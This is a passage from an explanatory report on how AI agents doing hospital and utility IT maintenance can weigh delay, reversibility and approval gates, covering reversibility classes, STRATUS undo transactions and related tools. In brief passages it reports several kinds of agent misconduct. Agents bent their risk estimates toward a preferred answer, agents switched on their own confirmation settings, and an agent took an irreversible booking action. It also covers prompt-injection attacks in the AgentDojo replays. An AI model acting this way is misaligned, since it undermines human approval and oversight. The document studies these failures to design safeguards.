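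Asking is worthwhile when the answer could change the plan. At the higher attack rate, an hour's wait adds 0.01 hours to the expected harm. If the agent has no rollback, the answer has to reduce the expected harm from patching by only about a twelfth to outweigh the delay, and an engineer who knows that the server also carries the blood bank's results could easily give such an answer. With a reliable rollback, even a perfect answer would prevent less harm than the wait adds. If nobody will read the question for twelve hours, the wait adds 0.12 hours, which equals the expected harm from patching without a rollback.

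The comparison applies only to choices the agent has authority to make. If the hospital's change control requires a person's approval, the agent has to ask for it, even when it calculates that going ahead is better. Otherwise an agent could justify skipping any approval by settling on a low enough estimate of *p*.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

One objection to this rule is that real agents don't have these numbers. A hospital may know roughly how long its last outage was, but it's unlikely to know whether the daily chance of an attack is 0.1% or 0.01%, and that difference reversed the choice between testing and patching without a rollback.

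A hospital that has installed 50 patches on similar servers without a failure can't tell from that record alone whether to patch immediately or test for a day first. The true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. At that rate, the hospital would lose about 0.35 hours by patching immediately without a rollback. It would lose about 0.33 hours by testing for a day, if the test still removed three-quarters of the failures, so waiting would become slightly better even at the higher attack rate.

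The agent only needs to know which side of the break-even point it is on, not the exact figures. It can often tell by looking up whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether outsiders can reach the server and whether another safeguard blocks the attack. If the answer is still unclear, it should prefer an option that does well across the plausible range. Patching with a rollback ready does well in all the cases above, while the results of the other choices depend heavily on the attack rate.

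An agent could also choose its estimates to suit the answer it prefers. A model that has spent an hour on a task may find reasons to believe the last step is safe. The hospital can reduce this risk by setting some of the inputs itself, such as the minimum failure rate the agent must assume for any untested change and the harm an outage would cause on each server. The agent should record its other estimates before it acts, so that a person can compare them with what happened.

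### Harm that hours leave out

An hour's outage does more harm at some times of day than at others. The rise in deaths that Neprash and colleagues found came from ransomware attacks, and the hours after an attack may be worse than the hours after a bad patch. An attacker may also steal or alter patients' records, which can do harm even after every server is running again.

A hospital could deal with some of this by weighting each hour of outage according to its harm. If an hour of attack outage is twice as harmful as an hour of patch outage, the expected harm of testing for a day rises from 0.27 to 0.51 weighted hours. Weighting all hours equally is usually a bad choice. Any set of weights, including equal ones, is a judgement about patients, so clinicians and managers should set them.

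The FAA ordered the ground stop because data from its radars and its communications with aircraft had become unreliable. Ryan reported that more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air and that the agency still let medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement operate. Grounding the other flights was costly, but it was the safe response. An agent that counted only hours of lost service would have tried to keep the planes moving. Likewise, a laboratory may need to stop a server that is delivering some results to the wrong patients. A wrong result may be worse than none, so any measure of harm in systems like these has to include wrong data as well as lost service.

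Expected harm also treats rare disasters like frequent small failures. A 0.1% chance of losing a hospital's systems for ten days has about the same expected downtime as a certain 14-minute outage. Most hospital managers would choose the 14 minutes, and they'd be right to, because wards can work safely on paper for a short interruption but not for ten days. An administrator could account for this by giving long outages more weight per hour, or by ruling out any action with more than a fixed chance of causing one. A fixed limit must also apply to the risk of waiting, or it will push the agent towards leaving dangerous vulnerabilities unfixed.

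### When the rollback fails

The 0.007 figure is correct only if the rollback always works. If it fails one time in ten and the service then stays down for the full six hours, the expected outage rises to 0.018 hours, which is still much shorter than with no rollback.

A failed rollback can also make things worse. For example, the old software might damage data that the new version has converted, turning a six-hour repair into a 60-hour one. If that happens in one failed patch out of ten, the expected outage is about 0.126 hours, which is longer than it would be without the rollback. The hospital therefore needs to test the rollback on a copy first. STRATUS, a system designed around actions that can be undone, builds this kind of preparation into the agent's tools.

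Removing a security patch also brings back the flaw it fixed. If the engineers need a day to produce a better patch, the server is exposed for that day. At the higher attack rate, this adds 2% of 0.24 hours, or about 0.005 hours, for a total of roughly 0.011 hours. The rollback is still the best choice, but the agent should report at once that the server is vulnerable again, because the service will look healthy on a dashboard.

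A service also doesn't recover as soon as the fault is gone. The FAA lifted its restriction after less than five hours, but airlines had aircraft and crews in the wrong places and needed three days to recover. After a 20-minute interruption, a hospital's results might arrive in a rush, some of them twice. An accurate estimate of *r* includes the time staff need to sort that out.

### One mistake at 200 hospitals

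A hospital can choose well and still contribute to a regional disaster. Suppose 200 hospitals use agents built on the same model to install the same patch on the same night, and each has a 2% chance of losing its results server. If the failures are independent, about four hospitals lose their servers, and the chance that 20 or more do is less than one in a million. If all the agents make the same mistake in the same circumstances, there is a 98% chance that no hospital loses its server and a 2% chance that all 200 do.

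The average is four hospitals in both cases, so the expected outage hours are identical. But an outage at 200 hospitals in the same region is more dangerous than one at four, because there are no neighbouring hospitals left to take the ambulances. Each agent sees only its own server, so none would notice the difference.

Copies of one model have the same training, so they are more likely than engineers at 200 hospitals to misread an ambiguous folder name in the same way. The engineers vary in experience and habits, and a few will probably notice something odd and call the supplier. Engineers also repeat each other's mistakes, especially when they follow the same instructions, and CrowdStrike's faulty file reached its customers with no AI involved. It is unclear how often copies of a model make the same mistake in maintenance work, and local differences between servers would prevent some of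 these shared mistakes.

The best protection is to stage the change rather than make it everywhere at once. If all 200 agents would make the same mistake, the other 199 hospitals can learn of it from the first one's failure. Waiting an hour after the first hospital makes the change would add about 0.01 expected outage hours at each of the others, assuming the higher attack rate. If errors were fully independent, the others would learn almost nothing from the first hospital. The real case is somewhere in between, so it still makes sense to start at a site where a failure would do little harm.

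Somebody has to coordinate the rollout, because if every hospital waits for the others, nobody goes first and all of them stay vulnerable. An attacker with a method that works on one hospital can also try it on the rest. A software supplier or a regional health authority could set the order and stop the rollout everywhere after an unexplained failure.

After the ground stop, the FAA similarly disabled a function on the routers where the trouble had started and, as a precaution, on more than 60 others, Airways Magazine reported. The other routers had not failed, but they might have had the same weakness. The FAA also paused installations of that make of router.

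A second copy of the same model makes a poor reviewer for similar reasons. If the first copy classifies a folder as safe to delete because of its name, the second may well do the same. A simple program that tests whether any file in the folder changed in the past hour is a much more independent check, though far less intelligent.

### The value of keeping a choice open

So far, waiting has helped only by allowing time for a test or an answer. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained more generally when waiting is worthwhile. Their example was deciding whether to develop a natural area. People can't restore the area once they build on it, but if they leave it alone, they can still build later, when they know more about what it is worth.

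Arrow and Fisher showed that comparing only the expected benefits of building on an area and preserving it makes building look too attractive. Preserving the area has an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because it lets people use what they learn later. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, or option value for short.

The folder named "old_messages" on the results server gives a simple example, again with invented numbers. Suppose deleting it would prevent three hours of disruption from a full disk. There is a 10% chance that it holds the only copy of live results, and losing them would be as harmful as a 20-hour outage. On average, deleting the folder now saves 3 − (0.1 × 20) = 1 hour. Never deleting it saves nothing, so deletion looks like the better choice.

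Now suppose the laboratory can find out what the folder contains. Nine times in ten, the agent then deletes it and saves three hours. Otherwise, it leaves the folder alone and saves nothing. The average saving is 2.7 hours, 1.7 more than from deleting immediately, so the agent should wait for the answer if the delay would cause less than 1.7 hours of disruption. An agent that compared only deleting and not deleting would miss this option.

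This argument favours delay only if someone learns something useful during the wait and the action is hard to undo. Waiting has no option value if the agent's question sits unread in a queue until the disk fills. Most of the reason to wait also disappears if the agent first copies the folder to another disk, because it can then restore the folder after deleting the original.

Arrow and Fisher's argument for delay also assumes that waiting keeps the choice open, which may not be true of security patches. A hospital can remove a bad patch, but it can't undo the theft of patient records. If the patch has a reliable rollback and attackers are exploiting the flaw, waiting is more likely than patching to cause irreversible harm, so the argument supports patching now. The same reasoning supports delaying a change that deletes data with no backup, or a patch that converts a database to a format the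 old software can't read.

If nobody has a test system that matches the hospital's own, the agent will learn more in an hour from a staged rollout that starts with one outside clinic than from leaving the patch in a queue for a week.

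## Reversibility Classes: sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Waiting is most valuable before an irreversible change, so an agent needs to recognise such changes before it acts. A command's name is a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone. "Delete" may only move a file to a holding area, while "update" may overwrite the only copy of a record.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a set of labels called Reversibility Classes, and software that assigns a class to each proposed action and decides whether to ask a person first. They also tested whether some of the promised undo steps work. Classifying actions by reversibility has precedents. *Revisable by Design* (2026) had defined reversibility classes for agents' actions in April, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve types of action by both reversibility and consequence.

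### The five classes

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact prior state | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget that a person approved in advance |
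| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort. Changes to access, passwords, availability or physical state also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action with several effects gets the highest class among those effects. The class is based on the tool working as intended, so the class of a restart doesn't reflect the chance that the program fails to start again.

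An action is R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. A full record of the prior state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

PocketOS could not restore its database itself because only Railway could use the backup. An agent may also be able to remove something but not put it back. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that took another member off a waiting list while trying out a booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place.

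The condition about outsiders is the hardest to meet. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, use the term "phantom compensation" for withdrawing an action when another party's reaction to it remains, as when a supplier has already acted on an offer. In a hospital, a doctor may treat a patient based on a wrong result, and correcting the record does not undo the treatment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends describing undo by its consequences as well as by the command.

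The condition also requires a prediction, because the software assigns a class before the action, when nobody can have seen the change. Whoever labels a change R1 is predicting that someone will notice a mistake before an outsider relies on it.

Applied to hospitals and utilities, the classes might look like this:

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an apparent duplicate from a power company's register of customers with medical equipment, after saving the record | R1 | The agent can write the record back, provided nobody outside has used the changed list |
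| Order a pump part that the company can cancel for a small fixed fee | R2 | Cancelling has a known cost |
| Pause the feed to a central heart monitor | R3 | Every change to availability belongs here, even if the feed can restart in seconds |
| Resend the night's blood results to an outside clinic | R4 | Nobody can take back what the clinic has read |

The clinic may badly need those results. R4 means that a person has to authorise the action, not that the action is wrong.

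### From a tool call to an approval request

The software works with tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. An MCP server is a program that offers agents tools, such as one for reading files. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers and gave each tool a base class according to its broadest effect.

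Suppose an agent calls a tool that runs database commands. The base class might be R4, because some commands delete records permanently. The classifier then checks the call's arguments, such as the text of the command, against an ordered list of rules and applies the first rule that matches. One rule might lower the class to R0 for a simple query that only reads a table. If no rule matches or an argument is missing, the base class stands.

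Rules that lower an action's class should describe a narrow form that is known to be safe, not just check that dangerous words are absent. For example, most database commands that begin with SELECT only read data, but some also run a function that changes it.

For a tool outside the registry, the classifier can fall back on hints from the server. MCP has four yes/no hints, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it reaches outside systems. As the standard's maintainers explained on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a server can give false hints, so programs must not rely on them unless they trust the server. The classifier translates trusted hints as follows:

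- A tool that only reads becomes R0.
- A tool that makes changes and reaches outside systems becomes R4.
- A tool that makes changes only within a closed system becomes R3 if they are destructive and R1 if not.

An unknown tool without trusted hints is R4.

A hospital can lower an action's class by saving the prior state. It must declare what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy, and it must confirm that the copy exists before the call. Otherwise the original class applies. A saved settings file cannot lower the class of a call that also makes a payment, changes someone's access, triggers another automatic process or discloses information. The classifier doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete, so the hospital needs another system for that. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead describes software that looks for a sequence of undo steps before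 each call and blocks the call if it finds none good enough.

The last step is the gate, which by default requires a person's approval for any action classed R2 or higher. It leaves R0 and R1 actions to any other rules in the program that runs the agent. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the gate treats any call that could send data elsewhere as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. An agent on the results server will nearly always have read something, so it would need approval to message the supplier's help desk until the hospital added that address to the list.

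A gate like this would be a large change from current practice. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated that 90% of destructive tools on servers in the official MCP registry have no server-side confirmation step. They also examined 41 popular open-source agent applications and toolkits. By default, 32 had no approval step, and in 39, marking a tool as destructive made no difference. More accurate labels will therefore have no effect in those 39 programs unless the programs start to act on them.

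Some servers do require confirmation, but the agent can supply it itself. When Yao and colleagues gave agents a delete tool with a confirmation setting, the models switched it on themselves.

### How far to trust the labels

The base classes are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote and checked with AI assistance. They labelled 333 of the 536 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. The software applied its rules as expected in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks don't show that the rules are right.

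One person, the paper's co-author Sufi, has reviewed the labels for a sample of 150 tools. He rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His rating matched the draft for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. He made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and the authors found errors in some of those suggestions. The review is therefore not independent and does not measure accuracy.

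The match rate of 51% also makes the registry look worse than it is, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, which are easier to judge. Weighting the results by the registry's mix of tools gives a match rate of about 74% overall and about 60% for tools that change something.

The R1 results are more worrying. Sufi confirmed only one of the 31 tools labeled R1 and put the other 30 in a higher class. R1 is the only class in which the gate lets an agent change something without asking, so on his ratings the gate would let through 30 tools that need approval. Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. The registry's definitions leave out incidental notifications, while a stricter reader may count anyone who receives one as an outside observer. A hospital should therefore treat an R1 label as unproven until its own staff have tested the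 undo step.

The registry also differs from the built-in MCP hints. The two led to different classes for 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare. At the gate's threshold, this would have changed the decision for 61 tools. The hints would have let through 20 that the registry would have stopped, including ten that their servers had marked as read-only and the registry had labelled irreversible. For the other 41, only the hints would have led to a request. Because both sets of labels may be wrong, these figures measure only disagreement.

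The hints cannot express compensation, so none of the 13 R2 tools in the comparison could match. Many servers also leave the hints out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Trofimov and Novikov found that servers had marked only 3.1% of 98,291 tools as making destructive changes.

A program can assume that a tool with missing hints is unsafe, but then it will ask for approval very often. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every application asked unless the hints marked a tool as safe. Destructive tools would run without enforced approval in 5.4% of application-tool pairings, down from 60.7%. But tools that had looked destructive and turned out not to be would trigger requests in 82.6% of pairings, up from 32.5%, and people may stop reading requests that arrive so often.

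### Replaying old runs through the gate

To estimate how often their gate would interrupt an agent, Waghmare and Sufi used 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests. In AgentDojo, agents do office, banking and travel tasks, and in some runs the material they read contains planted instructions from an attacker. In τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The researchers marked each recorded call at which the gate would have interrupted the agent. They did not rerun the agent, and counted later calls as if the interruption had changed nothing.

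| Policy | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions stopped for approval, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about every action that writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes with session tracking | 1,904 | 29 |

For harmless work, the classes were no better than asking about every write. Both led to about 1.6 requests per run. In all 1,112 customer-service runs, the two policies produced the same number of requests. The classes led to 13 more requests in workplace chat tasks and four fewer in office tasks, a net increase of nine. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

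The classes can reduce interruptions only if an agent makes many changes that it can undo. Saving copies of files beforehand removed just one request from the harmless runs, because only one addition to a file qualified. A maintenance agent that edits settings all night might benefit much more, but the replay included no such work.

The attack results look better, but they provide little evidence about accidents. Attackers achieved their goal in 47 of the 949 runs with planted instructions, and the researchers could tie 29 of those successes to a particular action. The gate would have required confirmation before all 29. It caught 11 more than the simple rule, all because it treated a web visit as a possible leak once the agent had read some data. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18, the same number as the simple rule. Tracking possible leaks may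 help prevent data theft, but it wouldn't stop an agent from restarting the wrong program.

### Undoing one change can erase another

The recovery tests are more useful for maintenance work. In one set, an agent edited a text file and the researchers then tried to remove that edit, in some cases after a colleague had also edited the file. They repeated each case with four versions of the file.

| What the colleague changed | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Merge the versions |
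|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| A different paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Stopped and kept the colleague's work | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
| The same line | Erased the colleague's work | Stopped and kept the colleague's work | Stopped and kept the colleague's work |

The merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what. In all eight cases where the colleague had made a later edit, restoring the saved file returned it exactly to its earlier state but erased the colleague's work. A test that only compared the file with the saved copy would have passed all eight.

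Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in Git. A commit is a saved set of changes, and the registry labelled committing as R1 because a standard command undoes the latest commit. The command normally worked, but when a colleague had committed after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work could be recovered if somebody noticed. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the mistake.

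The undo command also failed if the agent had committed while merging two branches. It restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress, so the R1 label holds only under certain conditions.

In SQLite, a widely used database program, the researchers had the agent create a table, a colleague add a row to it, and the agent then undo its work by deleting the table. This returned the database to exactly its original state, but it also deleted the colleague's row. When the agent changed existing data, the tool made each change permanent before reporting back, so the database's rollback command could not reverse it. These changes could be undone only if someone had saved the old values. The safest undo restored an old value only if the current value was still the one the agent had written.

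Some actions destroy unsaved work. When the researchers restarted Chromium and Firefox, both lost unsaved text in a web form. Reopening a closed tab in Chromium, Firefox or Safari did not recover an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor. An agent that restarts a ward computer could therefore delete a nurse's half-written note without changing any files.

These were small tests on synthetic files and databases, with two to four versions of each case, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often. None involved a live hospital or utility system. In every test, the colleague's edit finished before the undo began. On a server that receives results every few seconds, a new message could arrive between the check and the restore, and even the safer methods could then fail.

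### Reversible actions that still do harm

An action's reversibility class indicates whether someone can restore the system to its previous state, but not what happens to patients in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this and do not offer their classes as a replacement for a severity rating.

A death in a neonatal intensive care unit in Bucharest shows the difference. *The Role of POCUS and Monitoring Systems during Emergency Pericardial Effusion* (Cîrstoveanu, Bratu and colleagues, 2024) describes a nurse who meant to silence a baby's alarms while checking the infusion pumps. The nurse instead pressed the button next to the silence button, which paused all the alarms for three minutes. During the pause, fluid around the baby's heart stopped it from beating properly. Staff noticed too late and could not resuscitate him.

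Pressing the button again would have ended the pause. The fluid came from a catheter complication, but the pause removed the warning when staff needed it. The unit recorded 16 such complications over 13 years. Nine of the babies went into cardiac arrest, but the unit attributed only this death to the complications. The unit and the monitor's manufacturer later shortened the pause to one minute, which limited the harm a mistake could do but did not make the action more reversible.

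Restarting a monitoring feed restores the service but not the record of what happened while it was down. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) reports that the central monitoring system of a heart intensive care unit lost its server connection twice on 18 January 2026, at about 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. No alert went off, and staff found out only at 4 p.m., when they tried to look at the recordings. The IT department restored the service by restarting the main computer, but the data from the gaps were permanently lost. Nobody confirmed any harm to a patient, though the missing data made harm harder to check for.

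Power grids depend on monitoring in the same way. On the day of the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, an analyst at a regional grid coordinator had repaired a faulty network analysis program by 1:07 p.m. but went to lunch without setting it to run every five minutes again, according to *Electrical Blackouts* in Issues in Science and Technology. Switching the timer back on would have taken moments. Because of this slip and a power line failure, the coordinator lacked a working analysis for most of the time until 3:34 p.m., so it could not warn the utility in Ohio that losing one more major line would overload others. The blackout began to spread about half an hour later.

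The classes handle a paused monitoring feed reasonably well, since every change to availability is R3 and the gate requires confirmation. But the rule applies regardless of who needs the service, so pausing the canteen's menu screen is also R3.

In other cases the gate does the opposite of what severity would suggest. Deleting expired logs without a copy is R4 because nobody can recover them, although nobody is likely to need them. Removing a household from the register of customers with medical equipment is R1 if the agent saves the record first, so the gate doesn't require approval. If the agent removes the household because it mistakes the entry for a duplicate, and a contractor cuts off the power that afternoon, someone's breathing machine may stop even though the record can still be restored.

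General severity scales only partly solve this. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agents' harmful actions from L0 to L6 by whether they are reversible, affect other people or expand anyone's access. Any action that reaches another person gets at least L4. This rule distinguishes changing a patient's monitor from changing a private file, but not from sending an unwanted calendar invitation.

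A hospital therefore needs its own severity rating for each system. The agent could then check whether either the severity rating or the reversibility class is high. For the register, a high severity rating would trigger a request despite the R1 label. The scheme allows exceptions that lower the class for anything except disclosure, so the hospital could record one for expired logs and let the agent clear the disk.

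## STRATUS and the design of actions that can be undone

Besides adding an approval gate to an agent's existing actions, designers can rebuild its tools so that it can reverse more of what it does. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around this idea. The system finds and repairs faults in cloud services without human help, and when a repair makes things worse, it undoes the repair and tries another.

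### How STRATUS repairs a service

STRATUS has four agents. The detection agent notices a failure, the diagnosis agent looks for the cause, the mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and the undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. An ordinary program, not a language model, decides which agent runs next.

Each repair is a transaction, a group of commands that STRATUS either keeps as a whole or reverses as a whole. Before starting one, STRATUS records the system's state and calculates how badly the system is doing:

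severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash has infinite severity. STRATUS recalculates the score after the repair. If severity has risen, the undo agent restores the recorded state. Otherwise, the repair can stand. When a repair does no harm but leaves the fault in place, STRATUS also returns to the original state before it tries a new plan.

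In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, the agent installs a bad version of a program, severity climbs from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression. They prove that between transactions severity never exceeds its starting level, provided that only one agent writes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. This holds because reading changes nothing, STRATUS keeps a repair only if it has not raised severity, and undoing a failed repair restores the state before it. STRATUS also limits each transaction to 20 commands.

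The guarantee has two limits. Chen and colleagues call the severity during a transaction hidden because the other agents don't see it, but anyone using the service would experience the rise to 30. The score also covers only what the monitoring measures. If nothing on the hospital's results server checks for missing results, deleting the queue would raise no alert, and the rule would let the deletion stand.

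STRATUS relies on its tools to prevent that kind of loss. They block any action that can't be undone, or replace it with one that can. For example, they move a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Before changing an object, STRATUS saves its state to a stack. The undo agent works back through the stack, starting with the latest change. This suits Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud programs, because engineers describe what should be running and Kubernetes works towards that description, so restoring the old description is often enough to undo a change.

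STRATUS stops only when the alert has cleared, the components look healthy and test requests succeed. In one problem, every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS kept going, found that a service was starting the wrong program, and corrected it.

### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks in which researchers break a cloud service in a test environment and ask an agent to fix it. They also tested versions of STRATUS with parts removed. All the runs in the table used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

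| Version | AIOpsLab repairs solved, out of 13 | ITBench repairs solved, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 (69%) | 9 (50%) |
| Retries without undoing the failed repair | 3 (23%) | 9 (50%) |
| One attempt only | 2 (15%) | 2 (11%) |

The best other agent with the same model solved 46% on AIOpsLab and 9% on ITBench.

On AIOpsLab, retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, apparently because failed repairs left the system harder to fix. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but a gap of six is unlikely to be due to chance. On ITBench, undo made no difference. Restarting the affected programs cleared the alerts in eight of the 18 problems, because it removed the artificial faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on real faults such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. They argue that undo still protects a system from side effects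 that trigger no alerts, which is plausible, but neither benchmark scored this.

STRATUS was also slow. It took an average of 14 minutes on AIOpsLab, compared with under four for the best rival, and nearly 29 minutes on ITBench. It retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five times in more than 30%. With a first attempt and up to nine retries, each of up to 20 commands, it could run 200 commands on a failing service, although many of them would only read data. These attempts use a little computing time in a test environment, but several of them might interrupt the service on a hospital server.

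### Newer repair agents

Some of the same researchers later built a harder benchmark, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026). Its 90 problems include disk errors and cases with several faults at once. The researchers ran each agent with and without "noise", meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault.

| Agent and model | Repaired without noise | Repaired with noise |
|---|---|---|
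| STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's top score to undoing and retrying. But STRATUS led Claude Code, a general coding agent running the same model, by only three points, and trailed it by 15 in tests with noise. A strong model can apparently repair most of these faults without a purpose-built undo system. The case for undo then depends on the state failed repairs leave a service in, which SREGym did not measure because it counted only successes.

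When STRATUS misdiagnosed the fault, it still repaired 62% of the problems without noise. It made an average of 3.8 attempts in runs with a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 when the diagnosis was right. Such trial and error is much less acceptable when every attempt changes a system that a hospital ward is using.

In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated reading from writing more strictly. Only one component of their system can change anything, and it can use only commands on an approved list. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model, AOI solved seven of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems and STRATUS solved three. A simple agent with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved ten. Yang and colleagues also report that premature repairs by STRATUS corrupted the system. Exact undo should have made lasting corruption impossible, so the undo may have missed something.

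Another approach is to rehearse the repair. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built GuardedAct, which tries each proposed repair on a simplified copy of the system and estimates the blast radius, *B*. It then calculates its confidence that it could safely reverse the repair:

confidence = 1 − (*B* ÷ *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for that incident, and *r* is how easily engineers can reverse that type of action. Cai and colleagues set *r* at 0.90 for restoring an old configuration and 0.10 for a restart. GuardedAct acts alone if confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

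In 500 trials on a test social network, a model damaged 25.6% of the services that were healthy before the repair when it acted directly. GuardedAct reduced this to 5.2% and referred 35% of actions to a person. However, its formula compares each repair only with the other proposals. A restart passes whenever its blast radius is less than 44% of the largest one proposed. A dangerous restart can therefore pass if another proposal is much worse, so a hospital would need to add a fixed limit.

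Nearly all of this evidence comes from test systems. The research review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about rollback and related safeguards for agents.

### Tools that make changes easier to undo

An organisation can use techniques from STRATUS without adopting the whole system. One is the dry run, in which a system processes a command and reports the outcome without saving it. STRATUS uses the dry run built into Kubernetes. A dry run catches an invalid setting or a misspelt name, but not a program that will crash an hour after it starts.

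A snapshot records a whole disk or machine at one moment. It is useful when nobody knows which files an update will change, but it may miss data that a program holds only in memory. Versioned settings are more precise, because the system keeps each earlier version of a settings file and the agent can restore one setting without changing the data. The program still has to load the old version, which may require another restart.

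Railway's 48-hour wait before destroying a disk is an example of delayed deletion. The agent should not have permission to empty the holding area early, because a nearly full disk would give it a reason to do so.

Some jobs have several steps in different systems, and no single copy covers them all. Programmers handle these with a saga, a pattern that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. The programmer writes a compensating action for each step in advance. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

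Suppose an agent moves an outside clinic's results to a new server. It opens the firewall, redirects the results and then deletes the old connection. If the new server fails after the second step, the agent must send the results back along the old route before it closes the firewall, or the clinic will be cut off between the two actions. Deleting the old connection comes last because it is the hardest step to reverse. These compensating actions should be safe to repeat, in case the agent stops halfway through them.

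A staged rollout limits how much there is to undo, especially if software reverses the change automatically when the first site has trouble. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends measuring the share of harmful changes that such software reverses and the share of healthy changes it reverses by mistake. In the paper's made-up example, these are 90% and 10%. Most real changes are healthy, so software with these rates can reverse more healthy changes than harmful ones. If 20 changes in 1,000 are harmful, it will reverse 18 of them along with 98 healthy ones, and each needless reversal may interrupt the service.

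Automatic reversal can also be the default, so that the machine restores the old settings after, say, ten minutes unless the agent confirms the new ones. Some network routers have this feature because a bad firewall rule can lock out the person who needs to correct it. The agent should confirm the new settings only if the service works, not just if it can still log in. Optus, for example, could have set the gateway lock to expire unless a test emergency call went through.

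Designers can also give the agent fewer and safer commands. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), agents can propose only seven types of recovery action, and a separate program checks each plan against rules about which components must restart together and in what order. However, in a small pilot of network-management agents, *ANI-Gamut* (2026) found that higher-level tools made agents more successful but did not change how often they damaged something else.

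### Searching for an undo before acting

STRATUS prepares an undo for each change as it goes. POLAR, which Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for a complete way to undo a change before it permits the tool call. Someone first writes rules for each tool that specify which other tool reverses it and under what conditions. Before the agent makes a change, POLAR searches these rules for a sequence of inverse steps and gives each step a score, φ.

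| What the inverse step does | φ |
|---|---|
| Reverses the action exactly | *w* |
| Reverses it only under a certain condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensates for it at some loss, such as a fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Nothing, because the action used something up or had an outside effect | 0 |

Here *w* is the rule-writer's confidence in the rule, from just above 0 to 1. The loss also runs from 0 to just below 1. The score of the whole sequence is the score of its weakest step:

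φ(sequence) = minimum of φ(step)

POLAR blocks the call if this is below 0.80.

Losses therefore reduce the score of a single step, but they don't build up over a sequence. An undo with steps scoring 0.99, 0.86 and 0.81 gets 0.81 and passes. Multiplying the three scores would give 0.69 and block it. POLAR adds up losses only to choose between sequences that have already passed. A hospital using POLAR would also want a limit on the total loss, since many small losses can make an undo worthless.

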